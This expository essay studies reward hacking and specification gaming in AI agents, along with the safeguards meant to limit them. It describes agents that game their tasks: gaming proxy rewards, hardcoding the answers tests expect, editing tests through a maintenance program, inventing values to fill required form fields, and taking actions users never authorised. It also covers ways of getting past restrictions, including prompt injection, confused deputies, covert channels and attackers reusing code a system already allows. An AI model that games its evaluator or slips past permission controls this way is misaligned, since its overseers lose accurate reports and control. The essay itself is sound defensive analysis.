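Their pandemic simulation shows that a small set of actions isn't enough to prevent reward hacking. The agent could only raise, lower or maintain the level of social-distancing rules. The true reward balanced health, the economy and political cost, but one proxy left out political cost. Larger networks trained on this proxy imposed strict rules earlier, which controlled infections but raised the political cost, and their true reward fell.

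The traffic simulation also produced an exploit that used only ordinary driving. The designers wanted short journeys, but one proxy rewarded high average speed. Larger networks learned to stop a car on the slip road so that it never joined the highway. Average speed rose because the many cars on the highway no longer had to slow down for it, but the average journey took longer because the stopped car never finished its own. A designer could hardly prevent this by forbidding cars to stop, since ordinary driving requires stopping.

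### Exploits that the agent never finds

A hackable proxy makes it possible for an agent to raise its proxy reward while lowering its true reward, but the agent may never do so. Skalse and colleagues note that their definition is strict, because it counts even tiny reversals in how the two rewards rank policies. It also counts policies with high true reward and low proxy reward, which an agent optimising the proxy is unlikely to discover. In their example, an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way.

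*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a definition closer to practice. It counts reward hacking only when an agent optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than a base policy, such as typical human driving. In the earlier table, if the base policy earned a true reward of 5, both gaming and the overlooked exploit would count as hacking. An agent that slightly neglected its work and earned 9 would not count, even though honest work earns 10.

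*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) argues that hacking is inevitable whenever an evaluator measures fewer things than the designer cares about. The argument draws on economic work about how workers shift their effort towards the tasks their employer measures. But such a shift need not make the overall result worse. In experiments by Pan and colleagues, only five of the nine faulty proxies lowered true reward.

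So a ban that leaves exploits open can still be worthwhile. In the earlier example, suppose that after the ban the agent finds the overlooked exploit with probability *q* and otherwise works honestly. The average true reward is then

10(1 − *q*) + 3*q* = 10 − 7*q*.

If the agent finds the overlooked exploit with probability *q*, the average true reward after the ban is 10 − 7*q*, which is 8.6 when *q* is 0.2. Even if the agent always finds it, the reward is 3, which is better than the 2 the designer got before the ban. The ban would be harmful only if the overlooked exploit were worse than the original and the agent were likely enough to find it. For example, if the overlooked exploit had a true reward of −5, the average would be 10 − 15*q*, which is below 2 when *q* is above about 53%.

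None of these theorems gives a value for *q*, so researchers have to measure it by blocking an exploit and counting what agents do next. A measurement on one agent may also be a poor guide to a more capable one, which may find exploits the first agent never did. Pan and colleagues found that larger networks often earned more proxy reward and less true reward than smaller ones, sometimes after a sudden change in behaviour.

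## What grammar-constrained decoding guarantees and what it leaves open

A monitor can enforce a rule if every violation can be detected from what the agent has done so far. Rules about the format of a text often meet this condition, and grammar-constrained decoding enforces them while a language model is still writing. Developers use it because other programs often have to read the output, and one missing quotation mark can make a record unreadable.

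### How masking works

A language model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software around it draws one token according to these probabilities and adds it to the text. This repeats until the software draws a special end token.

Constrained decoding adds a grammar, a set of rules that defines which complete texts are valid. Bhat, Dandu and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, use the example of a record in JSON, a common text format for data with named fields. The record must give a city, a number of days and a temperature unit, which can only be "C" or "F". An unconstrained model might leave out some of the quotation marks. A constrained decoder prevents this by repeating four steps:

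1. A checker works out where the text so far stands in the grammar, such as which brackets are open and which field comes next.
2. The checker masks every token that can no longer lead to a valid text, which sets its probability to zero.
3. The decoder divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. The decoder draws one of the remaining tokens and adds it to the text.

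Let *p*(*v* | *w*) be the model's probability for token *v* after the text *w*, and let *Z*(*w*) be the total probability of all permitted tokens. The decoder then gives each permitted token the probability

*q*(*v* | *w*) = *p*(*v* | *w*) / *Z*(*w*)

and every other token the probability 0. Suppose the model has written the record as far as the unit, and only four tokens have any probability (the numbers are invented):

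| Candidate token | Model's probability | Permitted? | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, without quotation marks | 0.50 | No | 0 |
| "C" | 0.30 | Yes | 0.75 |
| "F" | 0.10 | Yes | 0.25 |
| "K" | 0.10 | No | 0 |

The permitted tokens' probabilities, 0.30 and 0.10, total 0.40, so the decoder divides each by 0.40 to get 0.75 and 0.25. The model's most likely token was badly formed, so the decoder can no longer draw it.

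The checker must track the position in the grammar because a token can be valid in one place and invalid in another. In a grammar for sums, a closing bracket may follow "(1" but not "1". Tokens also don't correspond one-to-one with the grammar's symbols, since a single token may contain part of the word "true" or two closing brackets.

### The exact guarantee

Grammar-constrained decoding guarantees that every completed output follows the grammar. Bhat and colleagues proved this for a decoder called GreatGramma and had a computer check the proof. At each step, the decoder allows an ordinary token exactly when the resulting text could still be completed into a valid output, and allows the end token exactly when the text is already valid. The proof assumes, among other things, that the grammar ignores a whitespace character between symbols. Python and YAML may not meet this condition, because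 spacing carries meaning in both.

The guarantee covers only completed outputs. If the software stops the model at a length limit, the result may be half a record that no program can read. A mask can't make a model finish, because a text field may always allow another word. Schneider's monitor likewise can't make a seller deliver. In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,000 tokens or 300 seconds to write each program. In one setting, the smallest model, Gemma-2 2B, hit the token limit in 6.7% of constrained runs and the time limit in 2.8%. Without constraints, it almost never hit either limit.

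The decoder also has to be correct. Bhat and colleagues found that the published design of GreatGramma could accept an unfinished symbol as complete. For example, it accepted "ab" for a pattern that must end in "a". This counts as a breach here because the restriction let through what it was meant to stop. Some other decoders instead blocked valid tokens.

Developers usually describe a record with a schema, which lists its fields and the kind of value each may hold. *ExtractBench* (2026), a benchmark for complex data extraction, reports that the structured-output modes of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each support only part of the standard schema language, so a service may reject a schema outright.

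### Valid records with false contents

Suppose a user asks for a five-day forecast for Oslo in Fahrenheit, and the model writes this record of the request:

`{"city":"Paris","days":3,"unit":"C"}`

A record can satisfy the grammar even if every field is false, because the checker compares the text only with the grammar and has no access to what the user wanted.

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) tested 21 models on both the form and the content of their output. All of them produced acceptable JSON more than 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right. The benchmark also tested schema enforcement on three models extracting data from audio sources. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share of acceptable JSON rose from 86.0% to 95.6%, while the share of correct values rose only from 23.7% to 27.0%.

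Most of these false values are probably plain errors, meaning failed attempts at the right answer that would be just as likely if the evaluator checked the value. In specification gaming, the agent gives a false value because it satisfies the evaluator. The invented accuracy figures in Thaman's experiment were gaming, because the checker tested only whether numbers were present. A benchmark that compares each value with the truth usually gives no credit for an invented one.

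Researchers can rarely tell from a single record which of the two has happened. They can learn more by changing what the evaluator rewards, or by asking for the same information in another form, and checking whether the false values disappear.

### How masking changes the model's choices

Masking also changes how often the model produces each valid output. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a grammar that accepts only 00000 and the 16 five-digit binary strings that start with 1. If the model assigns the same probability to every five-digit binary string, each of the 17 valid strings should appear with probability 1/17.

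Token-by-token masking produces 00000 half the time. The mask permits both digits at the first step, so the decoder draws 0 with probability 1/2, and the mask then forces the other four zeros. The decoder checks whether a valid ending exists but does not account for how likely the model was to reach one.

Park and colleagues proposed a correction in 2024 called grammar-aligned decoding. It multiplies each token's probability by the chance that the unconstrained model would go on to complete a valid text. This chance is 1/16 after a first 0 and 1 after a first 1. The weights therefore have a ratio of 1 to 16, which gives 00000 its correct probability of 1/17.

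Nobody can compute this chance exactly for a real grammar. Park and colleagues estimate it from earlier samples, removing the probability of beginnings that turned out to be invalid. Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) report in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* that this method can need thousands of samples before it starts to converge. On a task of writing database test files, its first 100 samples were further from the correct distribution than plain masking's. Their alternative starts from a valid output, repeatedly rewrites its ending, and accepts or rejects each new version according to the model's probabilities. Özgü and colleagues instead train a small program to predict the correction from the checker's state. On average, its measured distortion was between a fifth and a quarter of masking's, and it took at most 1.25 times as long.

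These corrections restore the model's original relative probabilities among valid outputs, including any exploits the grammar still allows. In a hypothetical example, a model does honest work with probability 0.2, uses one exploit with probability 0.5 and uses another with probability 0.3. If a grammar blocks the first exploit and the decoder samples correctly, the probability of honest work rises to 0.4 and that of the second exploit to 0.6. The second exploit gains 0.3, so 60% of the blocked probability is displaced to another exploit. In general, the displaced share equals the exploits' share of the probability that remains after blocking. Masking token by token can make this share larger or smaller.

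### Whether format limits harm reasoning

Restricting the form of a model's output could also make legitimate tasks harder. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) started the dispute over this with *Let Me Speak Freely?*, in which they tested five models on reasoning and classification tasks. They compared free text with prompts that request a format, a JSON mode that enforces valid output, and a two-step method in which the model answers freely and then converts its answer.

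On school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 76.0% in free text and 49.3% when the prompt asked for a particular JSON schema. Almost all of its JSON was readable, so formatting errors don't explain the drop. The prompt only requested the schema, so this comparison doesn't measure the effect of masking. In JSON mode, on a task of joining the last letters of several words, the same model always wrote the answer field before the reasoning field, so it answered without working through the problem first. On classification tasks, however, JSON mode often matched or beat free text, probably because it narrowed the possible answers.

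Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, measured the effect of asking for a format separately from the effect of enforcing it through masking. They tested ten models on four formats, using the same prompt with and without masking. In the six models with downloadable weights, asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and masking lowered it by a further 1.6. Most of the loss disappeared when the model answered in free text first and reformatted the answer in a second step. Three newer commercial models lost almost no accuracy when asked for a format, and sometimes improved.

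One of those three, GPT-5.4 nano, did badly when the decoder enforced a format other than JSON. Its accuracy on competition mathematics fell by 59 points when the decoder enforced XML. It filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints", which fit the grammar but don't answer the question.

*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical argument that masking can't make the correct answer less likely if the grammar permits that answer and the prompt and the model's reasoning are held fixed. This is because masking divides the answer's probability by numbers no greater than 1. In the paper's tests on eleven open models, constrained decoding did at least as well as unconstrained decoding when the prompt and expected format were the same. The proof does not cover a grammar that also governs the reasoning, because masking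 may then lead the model to reason differently.

Other measurements on individual models are less reassuring. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that enforcement lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B but by 25.3 points on Llama-3.1-8B, while requesting the format without enforcing it changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points across three models. *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026) found that enforcement raised one weak model from 0% to 75% on a data-formatting benchmark and lowered the much larger Hermes-4-405B from 92.5% to 35.0%. The small average loss that Lee and colleagues measured is therefore a poor guide to any one model. Developers have to test each model they use, and can reduce the risk by letting it reason before the grammar applies.

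### From form towards meaning

Some constraints restrict content as well as format, ruling out certain kinds of mistakes. In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) applied such constraints to TypeScript, a programming language in which every value has a type, such as number or text. Of the compilation errors in their models' programs, 94% were type errors and only 6% were grammar errors.

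The decoder tracks each variable's type and searches for ways to turn an unfinished expression into the type the program needs. In one example, a function takes text, and the model has just written the name of a variable that holds a number. The decoder blocks any continuation that would pass the number itself and permits one that first converts it to text.

Type-constrained decoding more than halved compilation errors. The number of programs that worked correctly rose by only 3.5% to 5.5% in relative terms when models wrote new programs or translated existing ones. A function that multiplies two numbers when it should add them has correct types. A function that merely returns the answers the visible tests expect also has correct types, so type constraints leave this exploit open.

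Biagiola and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same six models and found that unconstrained decoding usually produced more working programs. Qwen2.5 32B solved 82.3% of one set of problems without constraints and 72.3% with them. The type checker supports only part of TypeScript. For example, it rejects a call to a function that the program defines further down. When it blocks valid code, the model has to continue with tokens to which it assigned a low probability, and often reaches the token or time limit before finishing.

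The researchers then tested constraints on syntax alone. A checker that covered the whole language improved results by 2.5% for a 32-billion-parameter model and by up to 54% for a 2-billion-parameter one. Incomplete checkers cut the number of working programs by up to 97%, which shows that a faulty restriction removes valid solutions along with errors.

A simpler constraint is a closed list or range of values. Nguyen and colleagues limited answers to a mathematics competition to whole numbers from 0 to 999, and answers to the last-letter task to the right number of letters. These limits produced gains of up to 17.4% and helped more consistently than format rules alone. They rule out impossible answers but still allow a wrong number between 0 and 999. If the list or range omits the right answer, every permitted output is wrong.

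A designer can also take the list of allowed values from a database. Suppose a customer-service agent may write only order numbers that exist in the shop's records. It can no longer invent an order number, but it can still cite another customer's order. The software could also check that the order belongs to this customer and has the delivery status the agent gives. But to check this, the software must already have the right answer, so it could fill in the field without the model.

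### Fields that must have an answer

A required field can rule out the honest answer when the information doesn't exist. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested this on 13 models. Each model saw a social-media post with its like and reply counts but not the text of any reply, and had to describe how people had reacted, so any specific description was an invention. The models answered in prose, in a JSON form that accepted "insufficient evidence" or an empty value, and in a form that required a real value in every field. The table shows, for five of the models, the share of answers that contained inventions.

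| Model | Prose | Form that accepts "insufficient evidence" | Form that requires a value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Phi-4 14B | 92% | 98% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 gives the clearest evidence that a form can produce invented values, because its prose answers almost always stated that it had no reply data. Claude Haiku 4.5 invented nothing in the strictest form because it refused all 40 times to fill it in. Claude Opus 4.8 refused in 39 of 53 runs.

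These models could refuse because the forms were only requested in the prompt. Usman also ran five open models with a decoder that enforced the form, and they invented values in 98% to 100% of runs. Allowing "insufficient evidence" as a value did not help. But the same five models had invented reactions in 82% to 100% of their prose answers, so the form can explain only a small part of the invention. Usman did not run GPT-5.5 under enforced decoding, which would have been a more informative test.

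The type of field also matters. In a second test, GPT-5.5 had to fill in a form about a customer's phone call that nobody had transcribed. In all 20 runs, it invented a value for the customer's mood, which it had to choose from a fixed list with no "unknown" option. The required quotation went in a text field, which left room for an honest answer, and in every run the model wrote that no quote was available instead of inventing one.

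GPT-5.5's invented answers don't look like plain errors, since the model could report the missing evidence when the format allowed it. The answers met the form's literal requirements without giving its author real information, which fits the definition of specification gaming. But the experiment didn't reward completing the form, so it can't show that the model was pursuing a score. Usman attributes the result to training that makes models stricter about following a schema than about admitting ignorance.

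Designers sometimes instruct a model to enter a false value. *SO-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for extracting data from images, instructs models to choose the first item on the list when a required field has a fixed list of values, no default and no answer. A model that does this is following instructions, but someone who reads only the record can't tell the filler from a real finding.

*ExtractBench* (2026), a benchmark for business documents that shares its name with the earlier one, counts an empty value as correct and an invented value as wrong when the document has no answer. A model under constrained decoding can earn that credit only if the grammar allows an empty value.

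## What computer security learned from restricting programs

A grammar limits what a model can write, but most other restrictions on agents limit what programs can do to files, networks and one another. Computer security has studied such limits since the 1960s, when people began to share computers.

### Least privilege

Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) set out eight principles for designing protection in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. The best known is least privilege, under which each program and user gets only "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". In an informal working paper, *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics*, Saltzer (1973) credited the idea to David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency.

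In an airline booking system, for example, a reservation agent may make and cancel bookings but not print passenger lists. This restriction prevents a careless or dishonest agent from revealing a passenger list, but the agent can still cancel the wrong booking.

Saltzer and Schroeder expected the principle of least privilege mainly to limit the damage from accidents and errors. It also reduces the number of privileged programs that can affect one another, so misuse is less likely and auditors have fewer programs to check. They did not expect it to make programs work correctly.

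*The Structure of Authority* (Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro, 2005) uses the card game Solitaire to show which harms restricting a program prevents and which it doesn't. The game needs only to draw in its own window, receive the player's clicks and save scores to one file. If it has no other access, a corrupted copy can't delete the player's documents or read their email, but it can still "lie about your score". Likewise, a coding agent that can edit only the program it is writing can still hardcode the answers the tests expect.

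Saltzer and Schroeder also advise designers to refuse access by default and list what is permitted (an allowlist), because mistakes are then easier to notice. If a designer leaves a needed file off an allowlist, the program fails and somebody complains, whereas leaving a sensitive file off a list of forbidden files may go unnoticed because everything keeps working.

Even a careful design is hard to verify, because its designers would have to show that they had anticipated every threat. Saltzer and Schroeder report that testers had tried to break into many general-purpose systems and succeeded every time. They therefore offer their principles as warnings of likely trouble, not as absolute rules.

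### The confused deputy

A program can also misuse a permission on someone else's behalf. Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, tells a "nearly true story" from the 1970s about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers:

1. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run, in a system folder. The operating system let the compiler write to this folder so that it could record statistics about its use.
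2. Customers could name a file where the compiler would put debugging output.
3. The same folder held Tymshare's billing records. A customer learned the billing file's name and gave it as the place for the output.
4. The compiler asked the operating system to open that file. The operating system found that the compiler was allowed to write there and agreed, and the output replaced the billing records.

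The customer had no permission to write to the billing file, but the compiler did. Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it held authority from both the customer and the company and couldn't indicate which it was using for each request. The loss of the records was a breach, since the permissions were meant to protect them. Hardy traces the fault to the extra permission Tymshare gave the compiler. The code that wrote the output had been correct until then and became unsafe without being changed.

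Adding rules did not solve the problem. The compiler could have refused to write to other folders, but customers had good reasons to send output there. Blocking only the billing file would have left other sensitive files in the same folder exposed. Hardy recalls that each new permission made some secure programs insecure, and each new restriction broke some legitimate ones. By the end, the rule for opening a file contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

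Hardy's solution was to replace file names with capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable reference that identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The compiler would hold one capability for its statistics file, and the customer would give it another for the output file. A customer without access to the billing file could not give the compiler a capability for it. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capabilities of this kind and ordinary access control are fundamentally different.

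### Permission and authority

The customer at Tymshare could destroy a file without having permission to touch it. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) describes such cases by distinguishing permission from authority. A program's permissions cover what it may do to the things it can access directly, while its authority covers every effect it can cause, including those it causes through other programs.

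In their example, a program called Alice is allowed to read the password file and to send messages to a program called Bob, which isn't allowed to read the file. If Alice reads the file and sends Bob a copy, Bob has the authority to read it, although Bob's permissions haven't changed. Bob's authority depends on how Alice behaves, so a list of permissions isn't enough to determine it.

An analyst can work out the most that Bob could ever do by assuming that every program will pass on whatever it can. This reliably rules some actions out, but shows only that the rest might be possible. To find out which of those Bob can actually do, the analyst has to study how the other programs behave. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) proposes formal definitions of these limits.

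What an AI agent can do likewise depends on its authority, including the effects it can have through other programs. Suppose a designer forbids an agent from writing to the test files but lets it run a maintenance program that can rewrite them. The agent can still change the tests, even though its own permissions look safe.

Miller and Shapiro note that "least privilege" could mean least permission or least authority, and that the two differ greatly. The least authority a program needs depends on how it receives its inputs. Unix users can copy a file with either `cp` or `cat`. They give `cp the names of the two files, so it must be able to open any file they might name. With `cat`, the shell can open both files and pass them to the program, so `cat` needs access to nothing else. Unix runs both programs with all of the user's authority, although only `cp` needs it.

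### The confinement problem

A program that can't open forbidden files may still pass on information that it received legitimately. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considers a customer who gives confidential data to a program written by someone else. The customer wants the program to process the data without leaking it to its owner. Lampson divides the possible leaks by the kind of channel that carries them:

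- Storage channels are places such as files, where the program can leave data for its owner to collect.
- Legitimate channels exist for another purpose, such as the bill for using the program.
- Covert channels were never meant to carry information. For example, the program can vary how heavily it uses the computer, and its owner can observe the changes in speed.

The bill is the hardest of these to forbid, because the owner has to receive it. If the program may choose any of 1,024 amounts, each bill can carry 10 bits of confidential data, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. A stricter format with fewer possible amounts would leak less, but Lampson notes that eliminating the leak takes more drastic measures. The customer could calculate the bill in advance from published prices, which would leave the program no choice about the amount.

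A customer could also prevent leaks by forbidding the program to call any other program, but Lampson considers this impractical because the program needs the operating system, for example, to read its input. Under his weaker rule, the program may call another program only if the customer trusts the other program or confines it too. A shared service that looks harmless therefore needs the same scrutiny as the confined program. Lampson doubts that any rigorous method could find every channel in even a moderately complex system.

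Lampson also distinguishes programs that leak data from programs that do their job badly. Even if the customer blocks all unauthorised access, the program "may not perform as advertised", and the only general remedy Lampson sees is to certify the program itself. Bad work leaves incorrect output as evidence, whereas a leak usually leaves no trace. An agent that games its evaluator falls between the two, because its output can be inspected but has already passed the check.

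### When data could no longer run as code

The best-documented case of exploits moving elsewhere in computer security began with a flaw in how programs handle memory. Computers keep programs and data in the same memory, which *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes as one root cause of software vulnerabilities. In a common type of exploit, an attacker sent a program data that contained instructions, then used a memory error in the program to make the computer run them.

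In the early 2000s, chip makers and the developers of mainstream operating systems began marking the parts of memory that hold data as non-executable, so the processor refuses to run anything stored there, including code planted by an attacker. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) uses this as an example of a deterministic safeguard, which produces the same result every time, unlike a language model trained to refuse something.

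Preventing data from running as code left the memory errors in place, and attackers turned to reusing code that the computer already had permission to run. A program's own code has to be executable, and a large program contains enough of it for an attacker to combine existing pieces into almost any behaviour. The attacker gets the same result without breaking the restriction, because the attack has moved to code that the restriction allows.

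Developers responded with more defences, such as placing code at unpredictable locations and checking that a program moves between its parts only in expected ways. Attackers then looked for ways around these defences, but the defences were still useful because they made attacks harder and more expensive. We can't calculate from this history what share of attacks moved elsewhere instead of stopping, because attackers who gave up left no record.

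### Languages that prevent memory errors

Developers can also prevent memory errors by using a memory-safe language. Programs in the older languages C and C++ can read or write beyond the memory set aside for a piece of data. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent this. Rust's compiler rejects most unsafe code, and further checks happen while the program runs.

*Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports the results of Google's move to Rust in its phone operating system. In 2025, memory-safety vulnerabilities made up less than 20% of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time, down from more than 70% in 2019. Their number also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025), so their share did not shrink only because other flaws became more common.

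Google found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. Google's historical figure for C and C++ is about 1,000 per million. The Rust estimate is imprecise because it is based on a single flaw. If such flaws occur independently, the upper end of the 95% interval is about 1.1 per million lines, still only about 1/900 of the figure for C and C++. The Rust code is also newer, so people have had less time to find its flaws.

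The one flaw was in "unsafe" Rust, a mode in which programmers can use operations that the compiler can't fully check. About 4% of the Rust code is in this mode. Google can't ban unsafe Rust, because an operating system has to work directly with hardware and with code in other languages. Developers fixed the flaw before release, and another Android defence would have prevented attackers from exploiting it.

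Non-executable memory blocks one way of exploiting a memory error, whereas Rust prevents most such errors, so attackers can't exploit those in another way. Using Rust is therefore closer to repairing an evaluator than to restricting an agent. However, Google's figures count flaws, not attacks, so they can't show whether attackers moved to other kinds of flaws. These other kinds made up more than 80% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2025, and Rust programs can still have them. For example, a Rust program can show a file to the wrong user.

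### Why programs get more access than they need

The move to Rust also saved Google's developers work. Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review than C++ changes, and developers had to roll back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. Least privilege, by contrast, usually adds work, and many systems have departed from it.

In 1973, Saltzer looked for places where Multics, an early shared operating system, departed from least privilege. Any program in its innermost layer that used pointers (variables that hold memory addresses) could reach all the data in that layer, so a reviewer certifying one component had to inspect every such program for possible interference. Saltzer found no serious conflict between least privilege and what the system had to do, and he attributed most departures to "short-term programming convenience".

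Thirty years later, Miller and Shapiro observed that every widely used operating system, including Windows, Unix and the Macintosh system, routinely ran programs with far more authority than they needed. They didn't measure how much of the access went unused. Android has since made app developers choose from a set of permissions, and Christodorescu and colleagues point out that analysts can compare those choices with what the app's code does.

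Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro argue that a typical sandbox takes a fixed list of permissions when a program starts, but nobody knows in advance what the program will need, and its needs change as it runs. A generous list gives the program too much access, while a strict one stops legitimate work or makes the program ask the user for permission repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues warn that people tend to avoid or disable security measures that are too burdensome. Christodorescu and colleagues add that an AI agent's needs change with each request, which makes its policy even harder to write in advance.

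Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro propose granting a program access when the user asks it to do something. For example, choosing a file to edit can also give the program access to that file and no other. They describe two working systems that do this, a secure desktop called CapDesk and a prototype called Polaris that works with existing programs. This approach partly supports Saltzer's view, because a better design can avoid some of the conflict between security and usefulness. But it works only if the request identifies what the program will need, which a request like "find out why the program is slow" does not.

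### How far the comparison with attackers goes

The history of memory protection shows that exploits can move elsewhere even when a restriction works perfectly. It doesn't show how often AI agents will switch to another exploit, because attackers and agents differ in what they can gain from honest behaviour. A thief who can't get into a company's records gains nothing by using its website properly, so can only look for another way in, choose another target or give up. An agent that loses an exploit may still be able to score just as well by doing the work honestly, as in Thaman's log-file task.

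Attackers can also share methods and spend months on a valuable target, whereas an agent may have only minutes to finish a task. These differences suggest that agents will often switch to another exploit less readily than attackers do. The gap may narrow when doing the task honestly is impossible or much harder than using the next exploit. Training can also narrow it by rewarding whichever exploits still work, even if the agent never set out to defeat a safeguard. Charles Ofria's digital organisms, for example, evolved to evade the first two safeguards he tried, without any intent to do so.

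Saltzer and Schroeder distinguish measures that prevent accidents from measures that withstand deliberate attack. They consider the first kind very useful, but of little value against someone who can bypass it on purpose. Restricting an agent may require the second kind even if the agent has no wish to cause harm, because it can search for another way to finish its task far more persistently than a person who makes a mistake.

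A designer who wants a guarantee therefore has to assume the agent is hostile, as analysts of permissions do with every program. This assumption helps the designer find the exploits that remain possible, but not estimate how often the agent will use them.

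## Tool allowlists and permission systems for AI agents

An AI agent affects other systems by calling tools, so developers can apply least privilege to each call. The simplest permission system is an allowlist of tools. More detailed systems also check what each call would do.

### The path of one tool call

Suppose a user asks an accounts agent to pay an invoice from a paper supplier.

1. The model writes a request that names a tool, such as `send_money`, and its arguments, here the recipient and the amount.
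2. The surrounding software holds the request and passes it to the permission system.
3. The permission system compares the tool and its arguments with a set of rules. It then allows the call, refuses it or asks a person.
4. The software runs an allowed call and returns the result to the model. After a refusal, the model receives an error message, usually with a reason.
5. The model reads the result or the error and chooses its next step.

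Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) review 89 sources on agent authorization in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* and argue that software should decide separately whether to allow each tool call. A valid login shows who is asking, but not whether the user wanted the action. For example, an agent may have working credentials for a company's bank account but no authority to pay a particular bill.

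Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a working permission system that lets the coding agent Claude Code read and search files freely, because these actions change nothing. The agent can also edit files inside the project folder without a check, since the user can review and undo the edits. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to a classifier, a language model that judges whether the action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. A project's tests usually sit in the project folder, so auto mode would not by itself stop an agent from editing them.

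### Five levels of control

A developer can narrow an agent's access at five levels. The table applies each to the accounts agent.

| Level | Example of a rule | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Visible tools | The agent has tools for invoices and payments but none for email | It pays the wrong person |
| Current step | The payment tool appears only after a person confirms the supplier | It misuses the tool after the confirmation |
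| Arguments | The recipient must be on a list of suppliers | It pays a listed supplier the wrong amount |
| Returned data | The invoice tool returns a supplier, a number and an amount, but no free text | The amount on the invoice is false |
| Delegation | A helper agent may read invoices but not pay them | The helper reports an invoice wrongly |

Iyer and Babu (2026) explain in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* why it matters which tools an agent can see. An agent that only has to summarise an email doesn't need tools to send, forward or delete messages. If it has them, the user depends on the model to ignore any instruction hidden in the email. The software must both hide the descriptions of unneeded tools and refuse any call to them by name.

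*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) tested a filter that chose an agent's tools once, at the start of a task, and ignored the arguments passed to them. The filter either removed a tool the task needed or left that tool fully open to attackers.

Iyer and Babu's own system therefore decides again at every step. It offers a risky tool only if the tool lies on the shortest suitable path to the goal and the current state contains the required authorisation. If *s* is the set of facts established so far, *R* the facts the tool needs as input and *α* the authorisations it needs, the tool becomes available only when

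*R* ⊆ *s* and *α* ⊆ *s*.

In one example, the tool for sending email stays hidden until a trusted check has confirmed the recipient. This protection depends on who can record the confirmation. The defence failed in a test where a planted email was allowed to forge it.

Systems differ in how strictly they control the data that tools return. Claude Code scans tool results for hidden instructions and adds a warning before the model reads them, but the model still sees the text. Other systems keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions.

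An agent can hand part of a task to a second agent, called a subagent. Anthropic found that any delegated task would then look fully authorised, because the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message. Claude Code therefore checks the task before handing it over, while the original request is still available for comparison. It also reviews what the subagent did before returning the result, but a problem found at that stage leads only to a warning.

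### Planted instructions and the agent's own gaming

An outsider can plant instructions in an email, web page or other text that an agent will read, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection. An agent can also do something unwanted without any outsider, for example by gaming its evaluator. A rule that checks tool calls works the same way in both cases, but researchers have mostly tested such rules against planted instructions.

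Researchers usually test these systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark that combines ordinary user tasks with attackers' goals in banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack. They report how often the attacker succeeds and how often the agent completes the user's task. Neither figure measures whether an agent games its evaluator.

Good results on AgentDojo may not carry over to agents that game their tasks, because an attacker usually needs a tool call that the user's task doesn't require. For instance, paying an attacker requires a different recipient from paying the electricity bill, so a rule can block one payment and allow the other. But an agent that games its task often makes the same call as an honest agent, as in the data-entry setting with the empty file.

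A few tests cover agents that misbehave without an attacker. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) gave an agent an airline's written policy and let it handle customers' bookings. Of its calls that changed a booking or other data, 66.3% broke the policy, or 36.8% on a looser reading of the rule about customer confirmation. With their permission system in place, the share fell to 2.6%, and the agent completed tasks more consistently. Anthropic has also collected 52 real cases in which Claude tried to go beyond what a user had authorised. Both tests concern unauthorised actions, which an agent may take without gaining any score.

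### CaMeL: the plan comes before the data

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, which uses two language models and an interpreter. A "privileged" model reads the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out, without seeing any emails, files or web pages. A "quarantined" model extracts values from those texts, such as the amount on an invoice, but can't call tools. The interpreter runs the program one step at a time, tracks where each value came from and checks each tool call against a security policy before making it.

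An instruction hidden in an invoice can't add a step to the plan, because the program is written before the quarantined model reads the invoice. Christodorescu and colleagues also point out that software can analyse the program to check whether the plan matches the user's goal.

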